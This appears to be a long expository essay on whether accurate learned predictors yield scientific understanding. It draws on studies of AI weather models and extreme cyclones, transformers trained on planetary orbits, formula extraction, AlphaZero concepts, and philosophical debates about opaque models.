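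Taking more steps also gives a network more chances to add its own errors, so Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested networks on a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at the shortest time step reproduced rapid error growth. Networks that took equally short steps but saw only the slow variables did not, so the number of steps cannot be the whole reason. The network with the most complete data was also about seven times worse at forecasting the slow variables than the one with the least complete data.

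Researchers also trained networks to run backward, and one of these estimated past weather with useful accuracy up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days forward. Physics-based equations fail almost immediately when run backward, because friction and mixing erase the traces of earlier states.

The networks therefore seem to have learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one, in which small motions have their average effect but errors in them do not spread. This resembles Shmueli's case of a wrong model that predicts better than a right one. The simplification helps with next week's forecast, but a scientist who used such a network to find out how far ahead weather can be predicted in principle would probably get the wrong answer.

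### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to forecast the strongest storms from weaker ones. They trained FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, five times on each of five versions of the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For one version they removed every state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This took out a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. They then tested the 25 networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

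| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Strong cyclones removed throughout the tropics | Pressure barely below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed in the western Pacific | Many Pacific storms well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed in the North Atlantic | Many Atlantic storms well below 970 hPa |

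The networks trained without strong tropical cyclones predicted that a cyclone would weaken even when it was already strong at the start of the forecast. A forecaster relying on them would have had no warning of this failure, because they predicted ordinary weather and the paths of cyclones as accurately as the other networks. Their training data still included winter storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but those storms get their energy in a different way and did not help. Networks trained on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean made better predictions.

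Near the center of a cyclone, the pull toward low pressure should balance the effects of rotation. None of the networks that Sun and colleagues checked reproduced this balance within about 200 kilometers of the center, not even those trained on all the data. The more accurate networks had seen similar storms in training, but they reproduced the balance no better than the others. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same difficulty with unseen cyclones, though they tested only FourCastNet.

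### Records in one place and records everywhere

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about heat, cold and wind in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The physics-based model HRES consistently beat GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and other learned models on record-breaking weather. The study's data for 2020 alone included 162,751 heat records, according to Physics World.

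Six months later, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison was unfair. Its learned models predict an average of the possible outcomes, like the forecast of 25 for the town, and an average will fall short of most extremes even if the model is perfect. They compared ensembles instead, using heat records over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's figure to 9 to 16 percent, but the corrected ensemble still scored worse on extremes overall.

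Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that learned ensembles did better on heat and cold records, but the results for wind were mixed. The evidence for the most extreme heat is thin because they had only 28 cases, many of them possibly from the same heat waves.

These results are consistent with the cyclone experiment, because weather that breaks a local record may resemble weather elsewhere in the training data. In April 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as in any event in the training data for that region. GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), probably because they had learned from similar storms in other regions. In the cyclone experiment, Sun and colleagues had removed the strong cyclones in every region from the training data.

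Learned models still predict some aspects of cyclones poorly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that a learned ensemble called FGN predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated peak winds. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather generally predicted storm paths better than physics-based models, but not for the rare storms that turned suddenly.

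### What forecasters still use equations for

Sebastian Engelke, one of Zhang's coauthors, said in a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. The newer results count against this for heat, but the case for them is stronger with storms unlike any on record. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a weather model to find small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would have turned it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, but with a pressure more than 20 hPa lower. Nobody has observed such a storm, so there is no record to check the result against.

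Forecasters also combine learned models with physics-based ones. For the floods in North China in July 2023, researchers used Pangu-Weather to supply the conditions at the edges of a regional physics-based model, which then calculated the local rain. Forecasts of where more than 400 millimeters would fall were useful 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a global physics-based model supplied those conditions.

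Equations are most needed for climates unlike the recorded past. Forecasters can check a ten-day forecast after ten days, but they have no observations of a much warmer world to test against. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) describes an attempt to simulate how the storm behind the 2017 emergency at California's Oroville Dam would have unfolded in a warmer climate. One learned model, SFNO, lost almost all the effect of the added warmth within 24 hours, apparently because it drifted back toward the climate it was trained on. Other work cited by Sun and colleagues found that learned models kept fairly good short-range skill under climate change, so the failure may not be general. In the Oroville study, however, the researchers could judge the learned models only by comparing them with a physics-based one.

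How the climate would respond to more carbon dioxide is a question about an intervention, the kind David Cox had raised with Breiman. Physics-based climate models are also imperfect guides, because scientists tuned their approximate formulas for clouds to present conditions. But the equations for motion and heat would be the same in a warmer atmosphere, so scientists have a reason to trust those parts of a projection before anyone can test it.

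## Can a theory be recovered from an accurate predictor?

Scientists could trust a learned model's predictions for a warmer climate if the model had learned the laws of motion and heat from its data. Some argue that a sufficiently accurate model must have learned them. No network is large enough to memorize every possible orbit or storm. The most compact way to predict them all is to store the law and calculate each case from it, and networks tend to favor simple patterns. If this argument is right, scientists could train a predictor first and then extract the theory from it.

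The argument assumes that no other compact rule gives the same predictions. But Kepler's ellipses predict the planets' positions very well without including a force. Researchers therefore ask whether a predictor contains a world model (a representation of the states and laws that produce its data) or only shortcuts that give the right answers in familiar cases.

### A network that predicts orbits

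Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a world model in a network trained on orbits, where the correct law is known. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, ignoring the planets' weak pull on one another. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position from all the earlier ones.

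The network predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues examined what the network had learned with a test they call an inductive bias probe. They gave the network small amounts of data about a new task and studied how it generalized to new cases. A network that has learned Newton's mechanics should favor patterns that depend on masses, positions and velocities.

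One of their simpler examples shows how the probe works. A marker moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1, and at each step it goes left, goes right or stays. A network learns to predict legal moves from the sequence so far. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2, so a network that keeps track of the position should treat them alike. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, train the network a little further on 100 labeled sequences, and ask it to label others. They repeat this with 100 random labelings. If $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ are the network's labels for two sequences, the two scores are

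$$S = P(\hat y = \hat y' \mid \text{same position}), \qquad D = 1 - P(\hat y = \hat y' \mid \text{different positions})$$

A network that gave every sequence the same label would have a perfect $S$ but the worst possible $D$. The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They also tested networks on Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces on the board.

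| Network | Top prediction is a legal move | $S$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, five positions | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM (an older design), five positions | 100% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, Othello | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer with no earlier training, Othello | not applicable | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Learning to predict Othello moves did not make the transformer any more likely to treat games that had reached the same board alike. When the researchers trained such networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real board. The networks had recovered about as much of the board as their original task required. The earlier training still helped the transformer judge which player had more pieces, raising its accuracy from 75 to 96 percent.

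### Five laws of gravity

On the orbit version of the probe, the network often made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in similar states. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, or trained it further on a new task, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1 percent of the observations, and it predicted the rest poorly.

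They also fine-tuned the network on about 10,000 simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that matched its predictions. In symbolic regression, a program builds formulas from variables, constants and operations such as addition, keeps those that fit well without being too long, and varies them to produce new ones. The researchers ran the search on five random samples of the network's predictions.

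| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Correct law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of the five formulas includes both masses, and three leave out the distance $r$. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the researchers applied it to a simple method that knew the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search did not cause these omissions.

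Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that its force predictions follow no consistent law. A formula search always returns a formula, and if the predictions are bad enough, the result depends on which errors are in the sample.

### Repairing the map

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each axis, which spanned 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometers wide. The network represented each bin by a list of 768 numbers, initially random. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other, but their lists started out as unrelated as those of any other two bins, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbors.

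It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues searched the finished network for the weighted sum of the 768 numbers that best gave a bin's position, and the $R^2$ was about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points, from which nobody could calculate an accurate distance, let alone a force that depends on it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might have stored a better map in a more complicated form, and its accurate forecasts suggest that it could somehow recover positions.

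Using fewer bins improves the map but makes positions less precise. In smaller experiments with waves, doubling the number of bins required slightly more than twice as much data for an equally good map. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network the coordinates themselves as numbers. Vafa's team had tried this and found that bins worked better, probably because a network's small errors accumulate when it bases new predictions on its earlier ones, and some simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong ones. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins for every amount of data they tried.

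### Why a short memory led to forces

Even then, the network did not represent forces precisely until Liu and colleagues restricted it to the last two positions. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws imply approximately

$$\vec r_{\text{next}} = 2\vec r_{\text{now}} - \vec r_{\text{last}} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_{\text{now}}}{|\vec r_{\text{now}}|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

where the star is at the origin. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the star. A network that has only two positions can easily calculate the straight line, so most of what it has left to learn is the force.

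A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and predict that the planet will continue along it, which also handles noise better. Suppose a planet moves 0.2 units between observations and each measured coordinate is typically off by 0.01. The movement calculated from two positions is then off by about 0.014, or 7 percent, while an ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out most of the errors.

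Liu and colleagues checked which quantities they could read from each network's internal values with a weighted sum.

| Positions available | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer memory also made better long-range forecasts. Someone who chose between the two networks by accuracy, as Breiman recommended, would have found the ellipses and missed the force law. The ellipses would still have been a real discovery for a scientist who knew neither, since Newton worked from Kepler's results.

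Of the three changes, the limit of two positions put in the most physics. Continuous coordinates only add information about which places are near each other, and noise is useful for many kinds of forecast. Liu and colleagues describe the limit as a general assumption that nature works locally, but two is the right number because forces determine accelerations, which is Newton's second law. A researcher who did not know this law could have tried several limits, but would have had no reason to prefer the smallest, which gave less accurate forecasts.

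Their simulated planets also all orbited stars of the same mass. In Vafa's data, the star's mass varied from half to five times the Sun's. Working out that mass requires at least three positions of the planet, because two don't show how much its path bends. A memory of two positions would therefore not have been enough for the original problem.

### Did the test erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, suggest that the original network had learned some of Newton's law and that fine-tuning destroyed it. They trained a network of the same size on orbits and, without training it further, fitted a weighted sum of its internal values to the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the correlation with the true force was 0.91. After fine-tuning like that of Vafa's team, it was 0.05. A weighted sum of the positions, fitted the same way,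 gave 0.45, so the network itself had carried out much of the force calculation.

They found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's record of speed and distance. They blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This objection applies more to the test on our solar system than to the test on 10,000 simulated systems, whose stars had different masses.

A formula search on the unchanged network's output produced a $1/r^2$ term plus a remainder that depended on the distance and the star's mass. This result is closer to Newton's law than any of the five formulas, but it does not multiply the two masses, and the force readings were typically off by about 25 percent. The network's version of the law is rough, like AlphaFold's energy function.

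The two teams also measured different things. Internò and colleagues showed that the force can be read from the network, while Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network uses Newton's mechanics when it learns something new. Vafa's team had already pointed out that many quantities can be read from a network, which does not establish that the network uses them. If a little fine-tuning erases the force, a scientist cannot rely on it still being there after adapting the network to a new problem.

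### Reading a formula out of a network

A few years earlier, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues had recovered Newton's law by building more physics into the network, in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They used 30 years of positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). Each body had one adjustable number, and a small network calculated the force between each pair of bodies from their numbers and the distance and direction between them. The program added up the forces on each body and divided the total by the body's number to get its acceleration. It also made the force of A on B equal and opposite to the force of B on A.

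After training, the researchers recorded the small network's output in 500 new cases and searched for a formula that matched. Out of more than 100 million candidates, the one that best balanced accuracy against length was

$$\vec F = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r$$

which is Newton's law, because $\vec r$ has length $r$ and cancels one of the three powers. The adjustable numbers turned out to be the bodies' masses, with an average error of about 9 percent. When the researchers put the formula in place of the small network and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 percent. It was largest for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Venus, which has no moon.

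The formula also predicted better than the network it came from, whose orbits drifted from the true ones after several months. Extracting the law was therefore useful even for prediction alone. The formula should also work at distances far outside the training data, where the network would not.

But Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into the design, as they stress, so the search only had to find how the force depends on mass and distance. The positions came from a NASA system that calculates them by fitting the laws of gravity to observations, so the theory was also in the training data, as it was for the learned weather models.

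### Concepts in chess and biology

Symbolic regression works when someone has already chosen the right variables. In many subjects nobody knows what these are, so researchers look for concepts inside the network instead. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) did this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

They compared the moves AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered and rejected. Write $z^+$ for the network's internal values after the chosen moves and $z^-$ for those after the rejected ones. A concept is a list of weights $v$ that satisfies

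$$v \cdot z^+ \geq v \cdot z^-$$

in every position studied, with the weights as small in total as possible. The researchers kept a concept only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, and if it was easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions. All four improved. Four players are too few to measure how much they learned, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, they seem to have learned something from AlphaZero that they had not learned from human chess. The published version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares finding such concepts to looking for a needle in a haystack.

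A predictor's most useful concepts may be the hardest for people to recognize. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85 percent accuracy, but the deeper layers, which matter more for its strong play, did so with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy.

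In biology, researchers often use sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that rewrite each set of a model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf review the results in *From Observation to Insight* (2026). In ESM-2, a protein language model, researchers found features that correspond to binding sites and common structural patterns, both of which biologists already knew about. A feature that matches something in a database is much easier to identify than one that nobody has named, so this method tends to find what is already known.

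The results for models of gene activity are worse. One study of Geneformer and scGPT, which learn from measurements of single cells, found that their internal connections reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. Another found that such models were no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene. The models do not seem to have learned the causes of gene activity, so researchers could not recover those causes by examining the models.

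### Building the mechanisms in

Posner and colleagues conclude that researchers should start looking for explanations before a network is finished. They propose "mechanistic world models", which would learn mechanisms while learning to predict. Such a model would have a set of variables, a library of mechanisms and a record of which mechanisms apply to which variables. For example, gravity would be one mechanism in the library, with two masses and a distance as its inputs. The model could apply it to the Earth and the Moon or to the Sun and Jupiter without learning gravity again.

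Training would minimize the sum

$$\Omega_p + \Omega_c + \sum_e L_e$$

where $L_e$ is the prediction error for system $e$, $\Omega_p$ penalizes complicated variables and mechanisms, and $\Omega_c$ encourages different systems to share mechanisms. No existing program does all of this, as Posner and colleagues say. The closest, COMET, learns a library of mechanisms and chooses among them for each object, but it handles only interactions between pairs and has not worked at a large scale.

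The proposal addresses the right problem, since training for accuracy alone gave Liu's team ellipses. But the two penalties might not have helped, because ellipses are simple and the same rule works for every planet in the training data. The force law would have a clear advantage only if the data also included motion that ellipses do not describe, such as that of falling objects or planets that noticeably disturb one another. Posner and colleagues also accept that larger predictive models might eventually learn mechanisms without a special design.

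### What is new and what is rediscovered

Most of the laws that programs have extracted from data were already known, a criticism that Posner and colleagues make of symbolic regression in general. Rediscovery is a sensible way to test a method, but it can make the method look better than it is, because researchers who know the answer can choose suitable variables and recognize the right formula in a list of candidates.

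*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes one of a few new results, from cosmology, by some of the researchers who later recovered Newton's law. They trained a network on a detailed simulation of dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. From the network they extracted a new formula that uses the masses of nearby structures to predict how concentrated the dark matter is. People can read and test this formula, which they could not do with the network. It will remain an empirical regularity, like Balmer's formula in 1885, until someone derives it from the laws that govern the simulation.

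The most practical result is a new class of antibiotics. New classes are valuable because bacteria become resistant to old ones, and only a few have appeared in the past 40 years, according to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*. *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* describes how Felix Wong and colleagues measured the effects of 39,312 compounds on bacteria and human cells, then used networks to predict the effects of 12,076,365 others. For promising molecules, a program removed pieces in different orders to find a small fragment that the networks still predicted to be active. Chemists could then look for molecules that shared a fragment.

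This led to a new class of compounds that work against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, and were effective in infected mice. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with the earlier discovery of halicin, an antibiotic found by a network whose predictions came without an explanation. But a fragment explains only why the network predicts that a molecule will work, not how the molecule kills bacteria. Researchers had to investigate that in the laboratory for both drugs.

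Predicting first and explaining afterwards has produced useful clues, but I know of no case in which researchers extracted a major new theory from a trained predictor. The clues came when people had chosen meaningful parts in advance, such as chemical fragments or the masses of cosmic structures. For general models trained on tables of data or on measurements over time, *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) found no general method that extracts rules or equations and checks them.

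It recommends three separate checks, because an extracted rule can describe a model correctly even when the model is wrong about the world. The rule should match the model, match the process that produced the data, and still hold when someone intervenes. Chemists can make the third check by altering a fragment and testing the new molecule. Cosmologists cannot rearrange galaxies, but they can rerun the simulation under different conditions and see whether the dark matter formula still works.

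## Can scientists understand the world through a model they cannot read?

Researchers have extracted a few formulas and clues from trained networks, but most of the networks scientists use remain unreadable. Philosophers disagree about whether scientists can still use them to understand the world, and the answer depends largely on what understanding requires.

The Dutch philosopher Henk de Regt has proposed an influential definition of scientific understanding, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding* sets out. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can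 tell that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside, because the molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder.

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, applied this standard to AlphaFold and concluded that it does not directly provide understanding. A biochemist who knows that oily residues tend to gather in a protein's core, away from water, can tell without calculating that a charged residue there will probably make the protein less stable. Nobody can get such an expectation from AlphaFold's parameters, so she has to run the model to find out what it predicts for the altered protein.

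De Regt's standard depends on the scientists' skills, so a model might become intelligible with practice. Forecasters who use a learned weather model every day may come to expect it to underestimate the intensity of strong cyclones. But knowing the model's errors does not tell them why cyclones strengthen. The standard may also be too lenient, though AlphaFold still fails it. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that a story invented to fit the facts could meet the standard, and that de Regt accepts that a shadow can sometimes explain the height of a flagpole.

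### Is opacity the obstacle?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists can understand a phenomenon through a model without knowing how it works inside. She mainly draws a comparison with a simple model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. He placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70 percent of its neighbors were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated, even though a coin could be in the minority among its neighbors without being moved.

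The model shows how mild preferences could segregate a city, and nobody needs to follow the individual coins to see this. Finding out whether such preferences actually did segregate a city requires evidence about why people move, and researchers gathered some only years later. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", and she thinks it limits understanding more than opacity does.

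She supports this with three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already know a lot about what cancerous moles look like, so they can use its results to explain why a mole needs a biopsy. Another, trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts 78 diseases. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine checkups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. The network therefore seems to rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests.

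The last network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence orientation. But the network relied partly on grooming and on how people posed, which prenatal hormones do not explain.

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied to Sullivan in 2022. She had compared a network to a program that calculates factorials, such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which people can use without knowing how someone programmed it. Räz and Beisbart argued that these people know what a factorial is, whereas nobody has a comparable description of what a network calculates. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are about 10²³⁶ possibilities, and people have labeled only a tiny fraction of them. They also argued that opacity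 and link uncertainty are hard to separate, because scientists who don't know which patterns a network uses don't know which patterns to investigate.

Past failures support both sides. Caruana's team found the misleading asthma pattern because some of their models were readable. Zech's team exposed the pneumonia network's weakness by testing it on X-rays from another hospital, which did not require reading the network.

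Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misidentified what is missing. Scientists fit networks to measurements of the world, so the patterns have a basis in evidence, but scientists don't know what causes them. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty". The term describes the dating-site network well, since the patterns were in the photographs and the mistake was about what had produced them.

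Sullivan has since given transparency a larger role. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, she argues that when mistakes would do more harm, scientists need both stronger outside evidence and a more transparent model.

### Hints that people can check

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that opacity does no harm when scientists use a network only to find an idea and then justify the idea another way. His best example is from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's signature, a whole number they can calculate from a drawing of the knot, and the geometry of the space around it. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 percent of the time. Three of the measurements mattered most to its predictions.

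The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed a formula. They found knots that violated it, corrected it, and proved that every knot $K$ of a large class satisfies

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c\,\frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^3}$$

where $\sigma$ is the signature, vol is the volume of the surrounding space, inj measures how narrow that space gets, and $c$ is a fixed number. The proof does not mention the network, so nobody has to trust the network to accept the theorem.

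Duede's other example is the network that forecast aftershocks. He thinks it improved the theory of earthquakes by drawing attention to certain measures of stress. This example is weaker because the group already knew about such measures.

In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi argues that scientists should use black boxes for discovery but not for justification. This rule suits mathematics, where a proof can show whether a conjecture is true. It would work poorly in weather forecasting, where people have to act before anyone can check the forecast, and where a long record of accuracy is a good reason to believe the next one. Checking also catches only the bad ideas that a model ranks highly. A laboratory that tests a network's top hundred suggestions will not discover a good one that the network ranked last.

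### Microscope, muse or teacher

Krenn and colleagues describe three ways in which computers can contribute to understanding. In one, the computer acts as a microscope for things that experimenters cannot observe, such as the movements of the sugars on the virus that causes COVID-19. In another, it is a source of inspiration. For example, researchers using a computer to search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure expected a dense crystal of ordinary NH₃ molecules, but the search found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers recognized a process familiar from acids and bases, in which one molecule gives a hydrogen nucleus to another. Chemists can now apply this idea to other materials under pressure without a simulation.

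David Srolovitz, a materials theorist, describes a similar benefit in *A panel discussion on AI for science*. He used to think AI was anti-scientific because it gave answers without understanding. He changed his mind when he saw that many reliable answers can serve as hints, much as theorists use simulations to see an answer before they have a theory.

In the remaining role, the computer is an agent that itself understands something. Krenn and colleagues knew of no example in 2022, but they proposed a test in which a computer teaches a theory to a student and a referee then questions both. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better, the computer counts as understanding the theory.

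AI systems have since come closer to this. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI model in 2026 disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians checked the proof, which used an unexpected connection to number theory, then simplified it and put it in context, so people did part of the explaining. Nobody can read the model, but mathematicians can read its proof and learn why the conjecture is false, whereas AlphaFold's predictions come without such an explanation.

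### Feeling that one understands

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that AI could give scientists illusions of understanding. When their tools predict a subject well, scientists might think they understand it more deeply than they do. They might believe they are considering every hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. They might also think a tool is objective when it reflects the views of the people who built it and supplied its data.

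The warning draws on older experiments. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write down how the devices work. In 2016 Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described invented natural phenomena to people, who said they understood a phenomenon better if they read that scientists had explained it. The effect disappeared if they read that the scientists were keeping the explanation secret. This suggests that people mistake access to other people's knowledge for their own understanding, but the subjects were not scientists working with AI.

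In 2026, Qianyue Hao and colleagues published more direct evidence about the range of hypotheses. They analyzed about 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while AI research covered an approximately 5 percent narrower range of topics. This fits the warning, although the study does not show whether the scientists noticed the narrowing.

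Language models may add to the problem because they can supply a fluent explanation for almost any result. *Position*, a 2026 paper on scientific discovery, points out that many incompatible mechanisms can produce practically the same data. An accurate prediction with a coherent explanation is therefore weak evidence that anyone has found the right mechanism.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

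The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge AI systems by their measured accuracy and not insist on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without being sure why it steadies moods. London added that medical theories about mechanisms are often wrong. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats can lead to sudden death. In a large trial, patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

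Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a similar recommendation for AI in general in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They want experts to certify how well a system performs, because the explanations other programs produce for it often do not match what it calculates.

But a drug trial shows what happens when doctors intervene, which researchers cannot learn from a test set. The pneumonia models did well on test sets but would still have endangered patients with asthma.

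Researchers can test whether a predictor is useful by running a trial of it. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either with the help of an AI system or in the usual way, by two radiologists. Screening detected 29 percent more cancers in the AI-supported group. This result is good evidence for using the system, and obtaining it did not require anyone to know how the system recognizes a tumor.

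London's comparison therefore holds for predictors that have passed such trials, but most have not. Even a predictor that has passed may need retesting more often than a drug, because hospitals replace their scanners and software every few years, while human bodies change little from one decade to the next.

### Can a black box have a crisis?

Historians of science often follow Thomas Kuhn in using "crisis" for a period when a theory's failures accumulate until scientists replace its basic ideas. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* that a black-box predictor cannot go through such a crisis, because engineers can only refit it when it fails. The paper cites the philosopher Mario Bunge, who wrote decades earlier that a theory dealing only with inputs and outputs lacks "conceptual handles", meaning parts that people can question or prove wrong.

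In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall tried to account for the part of the turning of Mercury's orbit that Newton's law of gravity left unexplained. He proposed adjusting the law so that gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which would make the orbit turn at the observed rate. The same change would also affect the Moon, and within ten years more precise calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled it out. Physicists could refute Hall because he had changed one number whose meaning they knew. If engineers refit a neural network to Mercury's orbit, they might change millions of numbers, and nobody could say in advance what those changes implied for the Moon.

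However, people can notice when a network fails in a revealing way. Researchers recognized that learned weather models lack the butterfly effect because they had a theory of how errors should grow. So a black box can contribute to a crisis in a theory that scientists hold, but it is less useful if they have no theory.

King argues that networks also blur the line between prediction and theory. A network that maps observations to predictions looks like an instrumentalist's ideal, but protein language models also learn something about structure from sequences alone, without being given that concept. Freeborn (2026) goes further in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, arguing that networks often understand, in the sense that they contain an internal model that follows real regularities and supports reliable predictions. But he thinks they usually fall short of the scientific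 ideal, partly because they unify different phenomena only weakly.

The networks trained on orbits fit this description. Researchers could read an approximate force from one of them, but that force disappeared when they trained the network a little further. A physicist, by contrast, can apply Newton's law to planets and then use the same law for falling apples.

### If prediction and control were perfect

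Suppose a machine could predict every outcome, tell people how to achieve any possible goal, and answer any question about what would have happened under other conditions. It would supply, one answer at a time, everything an explanation contains by Woodward's standard. People would lack only the ability de Regt describes, to see the consequences for themselves.

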